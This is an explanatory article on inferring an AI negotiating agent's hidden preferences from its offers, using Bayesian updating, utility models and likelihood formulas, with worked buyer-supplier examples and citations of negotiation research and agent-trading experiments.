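# Estimating an AI negotiator's hidden preferences from its offers

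## What is being estimated and what the offers can show

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for terms they will all accept. In the most studied form, called the alternating-offers protocol, two parties take turns. One proposes a deal, and the other accepts it, walks away or proposes a different deal, until they agree or run out of time. Each side sees the other's proposals but not how much the other stands to gain or lose from them. Asking seldom helps, because a negotiator that reveals the least it would accept will probably get no more than that.

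People now face this problem when they negotiate with AI agents. Such an agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that bargains for a person or organisation, its *principal*. Estimating its hidden preferences means working backwards from its offers to the payoffs that could have led to them. This is useful because most deals cover several issues. If a supplier cares a great deal about price and hardly at all about the warranty, a buyer who knows this can ask for a long warranty and get it for little extra money.

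### Issues, options and utility

An *issue* is one matter under negotiation, such as price or delivery date. An *option* is one possible way to settle an issue, such as delivery in 30 days. An *offer* names one option for every issue, so "$9,000" is not an offer if the delivery date is still open.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible package a number for how much the agent prefers it. Three issues with three options each make 27 packages, and in principle every one of them could have its own unrelated number. Nobody could estimate 27 numbers from a handful of offers. The usual way out is to assume that utility is additive, meaning that each issue contributes separately to the total:

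U(offer) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the *option value*, or how good the chosen option on issue i is for the agent, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. The *weight* wᵢ is how much that issue counts in the total. The weights sum to 1, so a package's utility ranges from 0, with the worst option on every issue, to 1, with the best option on every issue.

The assumption rules out some preferences. A supplier might mind a three-year warranty only when the price is low, and no choice of weights can express that, because in the formula a longer warranty always lowers the supplier's utility by the same amount, whatever the price.

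The agent also has a *reservation value*, the lowest utility at which it prefers a deal to no deal. This value depends on what happens if the talks fail, so it can be high for a supplier with other customers waiting.

### A buyer and a supplier's agent

Suppose a human buyer is negotiating with a supplier's AI agent over the price, delivery time and warranty of a machine. The buyer assumes that the supplier prefers a high price, a long delivery time and a short warranty, and that the middle option on each issue is worth half as much to the agent as the best one.

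| Issue | Worth 1 to the agent | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| Delivery | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Warranty | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

The buyer does not know the agent's weights. The agent might put the most weight on price or on avoiding warranty claims. Over three rounds, it makes the offers below. The last two columns give each offer's utility to two imaginary agents. The first has weights of 0.6 on price, 0.3 on delivery and 0.1 on warranty, and the second has 0.1 on price, 0.3 on delivery and 0.6 on warranty.

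| Round | Offer | Option values | Utility if price weighs most | Utility if warranty weighs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000, 90 days, 1 year | (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $10,000, 90 days, 2 years | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 3 | $10,000, 60 days, 2 years | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The difference matters for the buyer's next move. Starting from the opening offer, a request for the full three-year warranty would leave the price-minded agent with 0.90 and the warranty-minded agent with 0.40. A request for $1,000 off would leave them with 0.70 and 0.95, respectively.

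### Bayes' rule

To get from offers to weights, the buyer needs a way of revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard one. Each candidate utility function is a *hypothesis*, H. The buyer gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing any offers, its *prior*. For each hypothesis the buyer then asks how probable the observed offer x would be if that hypothesis were true; this is the *likelihood*, P(x | H). Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 over all the hypotheses, gives the *posterior*, P(H | x):

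P(Hᵢ | x) = P(Hᵢ) P(x | Hᵢ) / Σₖ P(Hₖ) P(x | Hₖ)

Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, work through a small case with a single issue. A buyer believes that the lowest price a supplier will take is either $100 or $90, and gives each a probability of one half. The buyer also knows that suppliers in this trade tend to ask about 17% more than their minimum. The supplier asks $117, which is exactly 17% above $100. Zeng and Sycara set the likelihood of that request at 0.30 if the minimum is $100 and at 0.05 if it is $90. The posterior for $100 is then

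(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.857,

or 85.7%, which leaves 14.3% for $90. The buyer's average estimate of the minimum rises from $95 to $98.57.

The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, six to one, so likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.01 would have given the same answer. An offer that is equally probable under every hypothesis therefore leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged. The posterior is also only as good as the buyer's idea of how suppliers set their prices, which here included the 17% habit that the buyer already believed in before seeing the offer.

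The machine supplier's first offer is equally likely under every set of weights, as long as each weight is above zero. It has the supplier's best option on every issue, so its utility is the sum of the weights, which is always 1. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, assume that a negotiator opens with a package of maximal utility and comes down from there. An agent that behaves like this opens with $10,000, 90 days and one year whether its main concern is price or warranty. The likelihood of the offer is 1 in each case, so the buyer's probabilities for the weights don't change. However, a buyer who was unsure whether the supplier preferred early or late delivery would now have good reason to think it preferred late.

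Evidence about the weights starts with the second offer, when the agent has to choose what to concede. It moved to the middle warranty option, and the price-minded agent lost 0.05 by doing so. The warranty-minded agent would have lost 0.30 by the same move, when it could have cut the price by $1,000 and lost only 0.05. If agents tend to concede in small steps, a low weight on warranty explains the second offer much better than a high one.

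The third offer is harder to explain, because even the price-minded agent could have given up the rest of the warranty instead and kept a utility of 0.90 rather than 0.80. Perhaps it was aiming for a utility of about 0.80 by that round, or perhaps its weights differ from the ones supposed here. The buyer can't tell which from the offers alone, and so needs a model of how the agent picks an offer in each round.

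The reservation value is harder to estimate. If the agent never proposes a deal it would rather refuse, its reservation value can be no higher than the utility of the worst package it has offered. After three rounds, that upper bound is 0.80 for the price-minded agent and 0.55 for the warranty-minded one. The only lower bound is zero, and the buyer must estimate the weights first to know which upper bound applies.

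Researchers first estimated a single number and gradually took on more. Zeng and Sycara's experiments covered only price and estimated only reservation prices. Over 500 simulated bargains in each condition, they scored outcomes on a scale that reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two sides split the gains evenly. When both sides learned, they averaged 0.22 and exchanged 24 proposals, compared with 0.18 and 34 proposals when neither did. When only the buyer learned, the score fell to 0.15, apparently because the buyer used its better estimate to take a larger share. Restificar and Haddawy (2003), in *Constructing Utility Models from Observed Negotiation Actions*, read each counter-offer as a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. *Inferring implicit preferences from negotiation actions*, a longer paper by the same pair, gives the example of a seller who asks $57 and a buyer who insists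 on $54. The buyer evidently prefers a chance of paying $54, with some risk of losing the deal, to paying $57 for certain. The sure price that the buyer would find as good as that gamble must therefore lie between the two figures. Restificar and Haddawy deliberately avoided Bayesian posteriors because they thought a few counter-offers were too little evidence for choosing among a huge number of possible opponents. Hindriks and Tykhonov agreed that single offers carry little information, and expected only about 5 to 30 moves before an agreement. They restricted the candidates, which let them use Bayes' rule to learn weights and option values for several issues at once, within one negotiation.

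### Whose utility function?

In the simulations of Zeng and Sycara, and in those of Restificar and Haddawy, the experimenters chose the negotiators' preferences, so they could check an estimate against the right answer. With an agent built on a language model, it is less obvious what would count as the right answer, because "the agent's utility function" can mean at least three things.

An AI negotiator's "hidden preferences" can mean the payoffs in its instructions, which might be a scoring table or a sentence such as "hold the price and be flexible on the rest". They can also mean the real preferences of the principal, which the instructions may capture badly. For example, a supplier with a full warehouse might gladly take $9,000 for a machine that leaves this week, but not have written that down. Or they can mean the tendencies of the underlying model, such as splitting the difference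 or settling early, which would show up in the offers whoever the principal was.

The distinction matters if the three do not always coincide, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the developer of the Claude models, gives good reason to think they do not. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's answers went into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) for that person's agent. The agents then traded real belongings with no further human input. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

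One participant ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. His agent had formed an accurate idea of his taste, but in ten minutes of conversation it had evidently not learned that he had no use for a second board. Anyone who studied the agent's offers would have correctly concluded that the agent valued the snowboard, but would have been wrong to conclude that the man did. Another participant told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. That offer reflected her budget and the model's liking for ping-pong balls.

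Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured the gap between agent and principal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agents then traded the books. The participants also ranked ten books, and each person's ranking agreed with their agent's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where chance would give half. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a chat, which is fair. But a trader who inferred such an agent's ranking perfectly would still be wrong about the person's preferences on nearly four pairs in ten. Anthropic also found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

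The size of the gap probably depends on who instructs the agent. *Agentic Interactions* reports that people differ considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want. A buyer negotiating with a supplier's agent cannot know how fluent the supplier is.

The model's own tendencies are easiest to see when everything else stays fixed. Anthropic ran the Project Deal market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. When selling the same owner's laboratory-grown ruby, Opus opened at $60 and got $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and got $35. A buyer who applied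 Zeng and Sycara's 17% rule would have estimated the owner's minimum at about $51 from Opus's opening price and $34 from Haiku's.

Instructions about bargaining style, by contrast, had little measurable effect. In Project Deal, participants who had asked for hard bargaining sold their items for roughly $6 more, but Anthropic traced almost all of that to the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. After adjusting for those prices, it found no significant effect of the aggressive instructions. The agents did not simply ignore what people told them, since one whose user wanted it to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy did so throughout. Project Deal was a pilot with volunteers from a single company, but Project Swap had a similar result. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more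 than the instructions did. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story, adds that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their lists so that everyone would get one, a choice that a ranking of books cannot explain.

*Agentic Interactions* finds a larger role for the people who design the agents. In its data, who designed an agent mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic interviewed its participants and turned their answers into prompts, which leaves less room for instructions to differ between people.

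The supplier's agent makes offers that reflect both its instructions and its model's habits, and the buyer of the machine sees only the combined result. A high estimated weight on price therefore means that this agent, as the supplier has set it up, gives way on price last. The buyer needs to know this to predict the next offer or choose a counter-offer that the agent will accept. The estimate is weaker evidence of what the supplier would say on the telephone. It may also go out of date if the supplier moves the agent to a different model before the next purchase, even if the instructions stay the same.

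## Listing the candidate utility functions and setting the prior

Bayes' rule assigns probability only to the utility functions on the buyer's list, which is a reason to make the list long. But the buyer will see only a few offers, which won't be enough to distinguish among the candidates on a very long list.

If the buyer listed every set of weights for price, delivery and warranty in steps of 0.01, the list would have 5,151 entries. The opening offer carries no information about the weights, so after three rounds the buyer has only two useful offers. Each is one of 27 packages, which makes 729 possible pairs. Even if each set of weights led to one predictable pair of offers, about seven sets on average would share each pair.

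The additive formula at least lets the buyer use an offer of one package to learn how the agent values others. Without it, an offer of $10,000, 90 days and two years would not help the buyer estimate how the agent values $9,000, 90 days and two years.

Hindriks and Tykhonov wanted a set of hypotheses that covered many kinds of opponent but was small enough for a few offers to narrow down. Each hypothesis combines a ranking of the issues, which determines their weights, with a simple shape for the option values on each issue.

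### Turning rankings into weights

There are n! ways to rank n issues by importance, or six ways for three issues. Hindriks and Tykhonov turn each ranking into weights with the formula

w = 2r / (n(n + 1))

where r is the issue's rank counted from the bottom, so that the least important issue has r = 1 and the most important has r = n. The ranks add up to n(n + 1)/2, and dividing each rank by that total makes the weights sum to 1. With three issues, the most important gets 2 × 3 / (3 × 4) = 1/2, the next gets 1/3 and the last gets 1/6. The buyer of the machine therefore has six candidates:

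| Order of importance to the agent | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, warranty | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Price, warranty, delivery | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Delivery, price, warranty | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Delivery, warranty, price | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Warranty, price, delivery | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Warranty, delivery, price | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To propose a good trade, the buyer has to find one issue that matters more to the agent than to the buyer, and another for which the reverse is true. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings argued that knowing the order of the issue weights is typically enough to make such trades, and Hindriks and Tykhonov rely on that argument.

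The formula can be badly wrong about the sizes of the weights, however. The price-minded agent of the earlier example, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, valued its third offer at 0.80, and the first row of the table puts that offer at 0.75, which is close. An agent with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 has the same ranking, and so the same row, but would value the offer at 0.95. Averaging over the six rows can't produce a weight above 1/2, because no row contains one. With ten issues, the top one gets only 10/55, or 0.18. This could easily matter with an AI agent, since an instruction such as "hold the price and be flexible on the rest" suggests very lopsided weights.

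A coarse grid is a reasonable alternative. In steps of 0.1, with every weight at least 0.1, there are 36 sets of weights for three issues, including exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For five issues there are 126 sets, only slightly more than the 120 rankings. But many of these sets differ only slightly from each other, so the buyer is unlikely to be able to tell them apart from a few offers.

### Shapes for the option values

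A utility function combines weights with option values, and Hindriks and Tykhonov allow three shapes for the values. A rising shape means more is better, as with price for a seller, and a falling shape means less is better, as with price for a buyer. A triangular shape peaks somewhere in between and drops in a straight line on either side, and each possible peak is a separate hypothesis. This shape might suit a quantity of goods.

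For delivery in 30, 60 or 90 days, this gives three candidates: rising, with option values of (0, 0.5, 1); falling, with (1, 0.5, 0); and peaked at 60 days. In *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019) set triangular shapes to zero at both ends, so the peaked candidate would be (0, 1, 0). They also extend the method to issues whose options have no natural order, such as which customer's debts to include in a deal. For these issues, a candidate can give each option any value from 0 to 1.

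The buyer's estimate can take shapes that none of the straight-line candidates has, because it is an average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If the rising and peaked candidates for delivery each have a probability of one half, the average is (0, 0.75, 0.5). That describes a supplier who likes 60 days best but would still rather have 90 days than 30. Hindriks and Tykhonov show how such mixtures can approximate complicated functions. But a buyer who looks only at the average cannot tell whether 60 days is worth about 0.75 to the agent, or whether it is worth either 0.5 or 1 and the offers so far are not enough to determine which.

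With n issues and m shapes for each, every ranking can go with every combination of shapes, so the full list has n!·mⁿ hypotheses. Five issues with three shapes each give 5! × 3⁵ = 120 × 243 = 29,160 hypotheses. For the machine, the total would be 6 × 27 = 162, but the buyer has already assumed a shape for every issue, so only the six rankings remain.

Hindriks and Tykhonov tried the full list in a service negotiation with four issues and 810,000 possible deals. Their learning agent, as the dealer, reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the buyer. An older strategy that made concessions without modelling the opponent got 0.64 for itself and 0.56 for the same buyer. Hindriks and Tykhonov left it to later work to check how close the estimated preferences came to the true ones.

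This kind of list also works with language models. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, had six agents running on GPT-4.1 negotiate over a sports facility, with five issues and 720 possible deals, only three of which met every party's minimum. When the agents negotiated without explicit estimates of one another's preferences, all six agreed in 37% of 500 runs. When each agent kept a list of hypotheses and updated it from the others' offers, all six agreed in 56% of runs.

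### Updating each weight and shape separately

The full list grows too fast for large negotiations. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore offer a scalable version, which replaces the one long list with many short ones. Each issue has a list of possible weights (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on) and a list of possible shapes, and the probabilities sum to 1 within each list. With eleven possible weights and three shapes per issue, the numbers compare as follows:

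| Issues | Complete utility functions | Entries in separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 162 | 42 |
| 5 | 29,160 | 70 |
| 10 | about 214 billion | 140 |

When an offer arrives, the program updates one list at a time. It holds everything else at its current average, calculates the offer's utility under each entry in the list, and raises the probability of the entries that come closest to the utility it expected. Every update must use the averages from before the offer, because otherwise the program would count some of the same evidence twice.

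This shortcut ignores the links between the parts of a utility function. In a complete utility function, a high weight on one issue forces the others down because the weights sum to 1. In the scalable version, each weight varies independently, which can reverse the conclusion the buyer draws from an offer. Suppose the buyer currently puts all three weights at 1/3 and expects the agent's second offer to be worth about 0.95 to the agent. The offer is $10,000, 90 days and two years, with option values of (1, 1, 0.5). Price and delivery together contribute 0.67. A warranty weight of 0.1 would bring the total to 0.72, and a weight of 0.6 would bring it to 0.97, so the higher weight fits better. With the full list of complete utility functions, the offer is worth 0.92 if warranty ranks last and 0.75 if it ranks first, so a lower warranty weight fits better.

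The weights on price and delivery rise too, for the same reason. Whether warranty still has the lowest weight after rescaling depends on how far the buyer allows the agent's offers to stray from the expected utility. Hindriks and Tykhonov say that relaxing the constraint on the sum of the weights does not affect which counter-offer looks best for the opponent, but may affect the predicted utility of the opponent's offers and therefore the quality of learning.

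In the test with ten issues and about seven million possible deals, the learning agents still reached better agreements than the two other strategies, but their lead had shrunk. A learning agent that began without knowledge of the domain also made some large missteps, proposing packages that were worse for both sides than earlier ones. With three or four issues, the full list of candidate utility functions is small enough to use, so there is no reason to accept this loss.

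### Sampled weights and Gaussian processes

A buyer could also let the weights take any values that sum to 1, instead of limiting them to rankings or a grid. The standard prior is then the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter for each issue. The proportions between the parameters give the expected weights, and a larger total means the buyer is more sure of them. With parameters of (1, 1, 1), every set of weights is equally likely. Parameters of (6, 3, 1) and (60, 30, 10) both give expected weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the standard deviation of the price weight is 0.15 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

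The posterior usually has no simple formula, so a program has to approximate it. One method draws a few thousand sets of weights, or *particles*, from the prior and treats them as a list of hypotheses. The user chooses how many to draw, so the amount of computation doesn't grow rapidly with the number of issues. But after several informative offers, a few particles may hold nearly all the probability, and the program must then draw new ones near them.

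Another method, *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, takes a long random walk through the possible weights. At each step it proposes a small change to the weights. It always accepts the change if the new weights have a higher posterior probability, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one. The distribution of the weights visited approximates the posterior. In its basic form, the walk has to restart after each new offer, and someone has to check that it ran long enough.

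Buron and colleagues do something close to the particle method. Their program generates a fixed number of hypotheses, each of which gives every issue a weight and a triangular function, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. They designed it for companies that sell unpaid invoices at a discount to get cash sooner. The discount rate can take any value within a range, so nobody could list all the possible offers.

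*Gaussian processes* dispense with weights altogether. A Gaussian process gives each package an estimated utility and a variance, and gives each pair of packages a covariance, which expresses how far learning about one should change the estimate for the other. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag (2019), in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, update it from comparisons. If the opponent turns down package u and proposes v instead, the program infers that the opponent prefers v to u. The estimate for any package x then changes by

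B × (k(x, v) − k(x, u))

where k is the covariance and B is a positive number that is larger when the comparison is more surprising. Packages that resemble v go up and packages that resemble u go down. The variances shrink as well, most of all for packages that resemble just one of the two.

A Gaussian process is attractive because it gives a measure of uncertainty for each package. But the user has to choose the covariances, and a poor choice can make predictions much less accurate. Buron and colleagues used a Gaussian process for a different purpose, predicting an opponent's next offer from its earlier ones, and the average error was 17.8 with one standard covariance function and 43.3 with another. The number of steps needed to compute expected utilities also grows with the square of the number of packages. That is trivial for 27 packages, but the 810,000 in the service negotiation would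 mean more than 600 billion pairs. Leahu and colleagues tested their model on only ten options arranged along a line, mainly to decide which questions an agent should ask its own user, so there is little evidence that it would learn much from a supplier's two or three counter-offers.

For a buyer working in a spreadsheet, the short discrete list is usually better. It needs one row per hypothesis and one column per offer, so the buyer can see how each offer changed the probability of each hypothesis. The posterior can also be computed exactly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model negotiators against simulated counterparts, sorts the counterparts into discrete types for this reason. The test specifies how common each type is and how it behaves, so the correct posterior can be computed after any sequence of moves. A buyer facing a real supplier has to guess the types' frequencies and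 behavior, but with a discrete list those guesses are the only source of error. The list stays short for up to about five issues with known shapes, since five issues have only 120 possible rankings. Sampling is worth the extra work when the shapes are also unknown, or when the buyer needs the sizes of the weights and not just their order.

### Issues that interact

Every version except the Gaussian process keeps the additive formula, which assumes that the agent's preferences on one issue never depend on the outcome of another. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020) acknowledge this limitation in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* but still use the formula, as most of the field does. Buron and colleagues aim to handle nonlinear preferences, but their model of the opponent is still a sum with one term per issue.

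Delivery and warranty could well interact. If the supplier has 90 days, it can test the machine thoroughly, and a long warranty will cost it little. If it has to ship in 30 days, it must skip the tests, and a long warranty becomes a serious risk. With the price fixed at $10,000, the agent's utilities might be:

| Delivery | 1-year warranty | 3-year warranty |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.0 | 0.9 |
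| 30 days | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The longer warranty lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 in the first row and 0.5 in the second, so no additive function can reproduce the table. A buyer who knew the other three values and assumed additivity would estimate the fourth as 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.6, but it is 0.2. The buyer would then ask for fast delivery and a long warranty together, not expecting the agent to refuse.

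If the buyer suspects a particular interaction, the simplest remedy is to add hypotheses that include it. Each of the six rankings could appear twice, once unchanged and once with a penalty for combining 30-day delivery with a three-year warranty, which makes 12 hypotheses. The buyer could also treat delivery and warranty as a single issue with nine options, but those options have no natural order, so the simple shapes no longer apply. Allowing for every possible interaction would again require estimating 27 unrelated numbers.

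### Setting the prior

Once the list is complete, each hypothesis needs a starting probability. Hindriks and Tykhonov recommend equal probabilities unless the buyer knows something useful about the opponent. Each of the six rankings then gets a probability of 1/6, so the expected weight of every issue is 1/3.

The buyer learns mostly about the shapes from the agent's role. A seller almost certainly prefers a higher price, so the buyer can drop the other shapes for price. The shape for delivery time is less clear, since a supplier that pays for storage might prefer 60 days to 90. A buyer who thinks this is possible could give the rising shape a probability of 0.9 and the peaked shape 0.1.

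Knowledge of the market can help the buyer set the prior probabilities. If most suppliers of such machines care most about price, the buyer might assign 0.25 to each of the two rankings with price first, 0.15 to each with delivery first, and 0.10 to each with warranty first. The expected weight on price then rises from 0.33 to 0.375, a modest change that a single informative offer could reverse. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest the more systematic approach of collecting the preferences of many negotiators in the same trade and starting from their average.

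For past dealings, the buyer must decide how much a small record should count. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a program for playing bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, and it uses a simple formula for this. When the program plays a buyer who cannot see the quality of the goods, it estimates the probability of high quality as

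(kp + h) / (k + n)

where p is the prior probability, n is the number of purchases so far and h is the number that turned out well. The constant k, a *pseudo-count*, says how many purchases the prior is worth. The same formula works for suppliers. Suppose the buyer believes that half of all suppliers put price first, and this supplier did so in all four earlier negotiations. With k = 2, the probability that it will do so again is (1 + 4)/6 = 0.83. With k = 20, it is (10 + 4)/24 = 0.58. A low k makes sense only if the buyer is dealing with the same agent as before, running on the same model.

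A good prior mainly saves time. In the employment negotiation that Hindriks and Tykhonov simulated, the agent that started with domain knowledge learned the weights very quickly, and the agent without it took longer. In their service negotiation, each side got the same score with either version of the agent.

A prior that is both wrong and confident does more damage. Suppose the agent cares most about warranty, but the buyer gives that a probability of only 1% and is 99% sure that price comes first. Suppose also that each new offer is six times as probable if warranty comes first as if price does, the same ratio as in Zeng and Sycara's example. The probability that warranty comes first rises to 6% after one such offer, 27% after two and 69% after three. A buyer who had started at even odds would have reached 86% after the first. The overconfident buyer may therefore spend most of the negotiation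 asking for concessions on the wrong issue. If the buyer had given warranty a probability of zero, no number of offers could have raised it. It is therefore sensible to give at least a few per cent to every ranking that the agent could conceivably have.

The opposite mistake is to let one odd offer override the prior. The program for the GLEE games keeps probabilities over a grid of values for the opponent's patience, and after each update it moves them part of the way back towards their previous values. This correction shrinks as updates accumulate. If the opponent's demand then stays the same for several rounds, the program counts that observation a second time so that its estimate does not lag for too long. These adjustments depart from Bayes' rule. A buyer with six rows can get much of the same protection by running the spreadsheet twice, once with equal probabilities and once with the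 informed ones. If the two runs point to different concessions, the answer still depends on the prior.

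## Choosing a model of how offers follow from preferences

To learn from an offer, the buyer needs a formula for the offer's likelihood under each utility function, in addition to the list of utility functions and their prior probabilities. That formula requires an assumption about how the agent bargains, because the same utility function is compatible with very different offers. For example, an agent that cares mainly about price could repeat its opening offer ten times or drop to its minimum in the second round.

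Konishi and colleagues keep this formula separate from the rest of their method, so a user can replace it without changing the list of hypotheses or the update method. The choice needs care because two reasonable formulas can lead to opposite conclusions from the same offer.

### A target utility that falls over time

Many negotiation programs first decide how much utility to ask for in the current round, then look for a package worth about that much to them. If the buyer can guess this *target utility*, hypotheses that make the offer worth about that much to the program become more credible than the others.

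Hindriks and Tykhonov use a target of 1 − 0.05t, where t is 0 for the opening offer and rises by one each round. On this assumption, the machine supplier's agent aimed for 1.00 with its first offer, 0.95 with its second and 0.90 with its third. If an offer has utility U under some hypothesis, that hypothesis gets the score

exp(−(U − target)² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 when the offer is worth exactly the target, and it falls along a bell curve on either side. The parameter σ says how far the agent's offers typically stray from the buyer's guess of the target. Its effect is very large, as the third offer shows:

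| σ | Score if price weighs most (U = 0.80) | Score if warranty weighs most (U = 0.55) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00000000002 | about 6 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.002 | 277 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 1.9 |

One offer leaves the buyer almost certain of the agent's preferences when σ is 0.05, but barely changes the buyer's beliefs when σ is 0.3. Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that a low σ makes learning faster but can produce wrong results if the buyer is not that sure of the agent's tactics. A person who meets an unfamiliar agent has only a rough idea of its target, so the lowest sensible σ is about 0.1.

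A straight line is only one way to concede. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of the field, give a more general formula. For an agent that opens at 1 and ends at a minimum of m, it becomes

target = m + (1 − m)(1 − s^(1/e))

where s is the share of the available time that has passed and e controls the shape. If m is 0.5, an agent with e = 1 has a target of 0.75 halfway to the deadline. With e = 0.2 the target is still 0.98 at that point, and with e = 5 it is already 0.56. Negotiation researchers call the slow type *Boulware* and the fast type a *conceder*.

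ChargingBoul, an agent from the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, uses the same formula. Its default settings are m = 0.5 and e = 0.1 (Shymanski, 2025, *ChargingBoul*). When 90% of the time has passed, its target is still 0.83, but a buyer who expected a steady decline to 0.5 would have guessed 0.55. Such errors in the assumed concession rate can distort the estimated weights.

ChargingBoul picks its offers at random from a band of packages around the target, and the band is four times as wide at the deadline as at the start. The random choice helps it explore the possible deals and makes its strategy harder to detect. Against an agent like this, the buyer should let σ grow from round to round.

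Other agents concede in response to the buyer rather than as time passes. A tit-for-tat agent, for example, gives up about as much as the buyer has just given up, so its target should fall after the buyer concedes and stay level when the buyer doesn't.

### From scores to probabilities

The score measures how close one utility is to the target, which is not the same as the probability of an offer. The agent makes only one offer at a time, so under any hypothesis the probabilities of the 27 packages must sum to 1. The buyer gets the probability by dividing the offer's score by the total for all the available packages:

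P(x | H) = score of x / sum of the scores of all packages

Suppose the buyer wants to compare equal weights of 1/3 with weights of 0.8 on price and 0.1 on each of the other issues. For the second offer ($10,000, 90 days, two years), with a target of 0.95 and σ = 0.1, the figures are:

| | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the offer | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Score | 0.51 | 1.00 |
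| Sum of all 27 scores | 2.51 | 7.07 |
| Probability of the offer | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The raw scores favor the lopsided weights by two to one, but the probabilities favor the equal weights by 1.4 to one. An agent that cares almost only about price gives all nine $10,000 packages a value of 0.80 or more, so each of them comes reasonably close to its target and it has no particular reason to choose this one. An agent with equal weights has only four packages in that range.

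Hindriks and Tykhonov update with the bell curve over utilities and don't divide by a sum over packages. Konishi and colleagues write that the probability is "proportional to" the score and don't specify the divisor. With the six rankings from the previous section, the buyer can skip the division because the sums are equal and cancel in Bayes' rule. The rankings assign the same three weights in different orders, and every issue has the same option values, so the 27 packages have the same set of utilities under each ranking. The sums do not generally cancel for a grid of weights, or when some hypotheses give an issue a peaked shape and others a rising one.

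Dividing in this way also assumes that the agent has no preference among packages equally close to its target. This is true of the standard version of the tactic, which picks one of them at random. But the learning agent that Hindriks and Tykhonov built chooses among packages worth the same to itself by proposing the one it predicts the opponent will like best. If the supplier's agent does this, it may have offered a longer warranty because it predicted that the buyer wanted one, and the offer would be weaker evidence that warranty matters little to the agent.

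### Softmax choice

The buyer can also do without a target and assume simply that the agent chooses better packages more often than worse ones. The *softmax choice rule* makes this exact:

P(x | H) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(y))

The sum runs over all the packages y that the agent could have offered. The parameter β controls how reliably the agent picks packages with high utility. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, so the price-minded agent (weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) would propose its favorite package with probability 1/27, or about 4%. The probability rises to 19% at β = 5 and 63% at β = 20, and it approaches 100% as β grows.

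The agent compares two packages only by the difference in their utilities. If one is worth 0.25 more than the other, the agent is exp(0.25β) times as likely to choose it, which is 3.5 times at β = 5 and 12 times at β = 10.

The justification for the exponential form goes back to 1959, when the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the relative probability of choosing one alternative over another should not depend on what else is available. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains, this condition implies that each alternative has a positive weight and that its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The softmax rule follows if the weight grows exponentially with utility. A simpler version uses the utility itself as the weight. According to Baarslag and colleagues, Lin and others used this version to classify opponents. Learning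 with this version is slow. For example, the machine supplier's third offer would have a probability of 0.059 under the price-minded hypothesis and 0.041 under the warranty-minded one, a ratio of less than 1.5.

The same 2026 paper estimates a parameter like β for decisions made by language models. It keeps this parameter separate from the *sampling temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. A buyer who knows the supplier's temperature setting therefore can't simply convert it into β.

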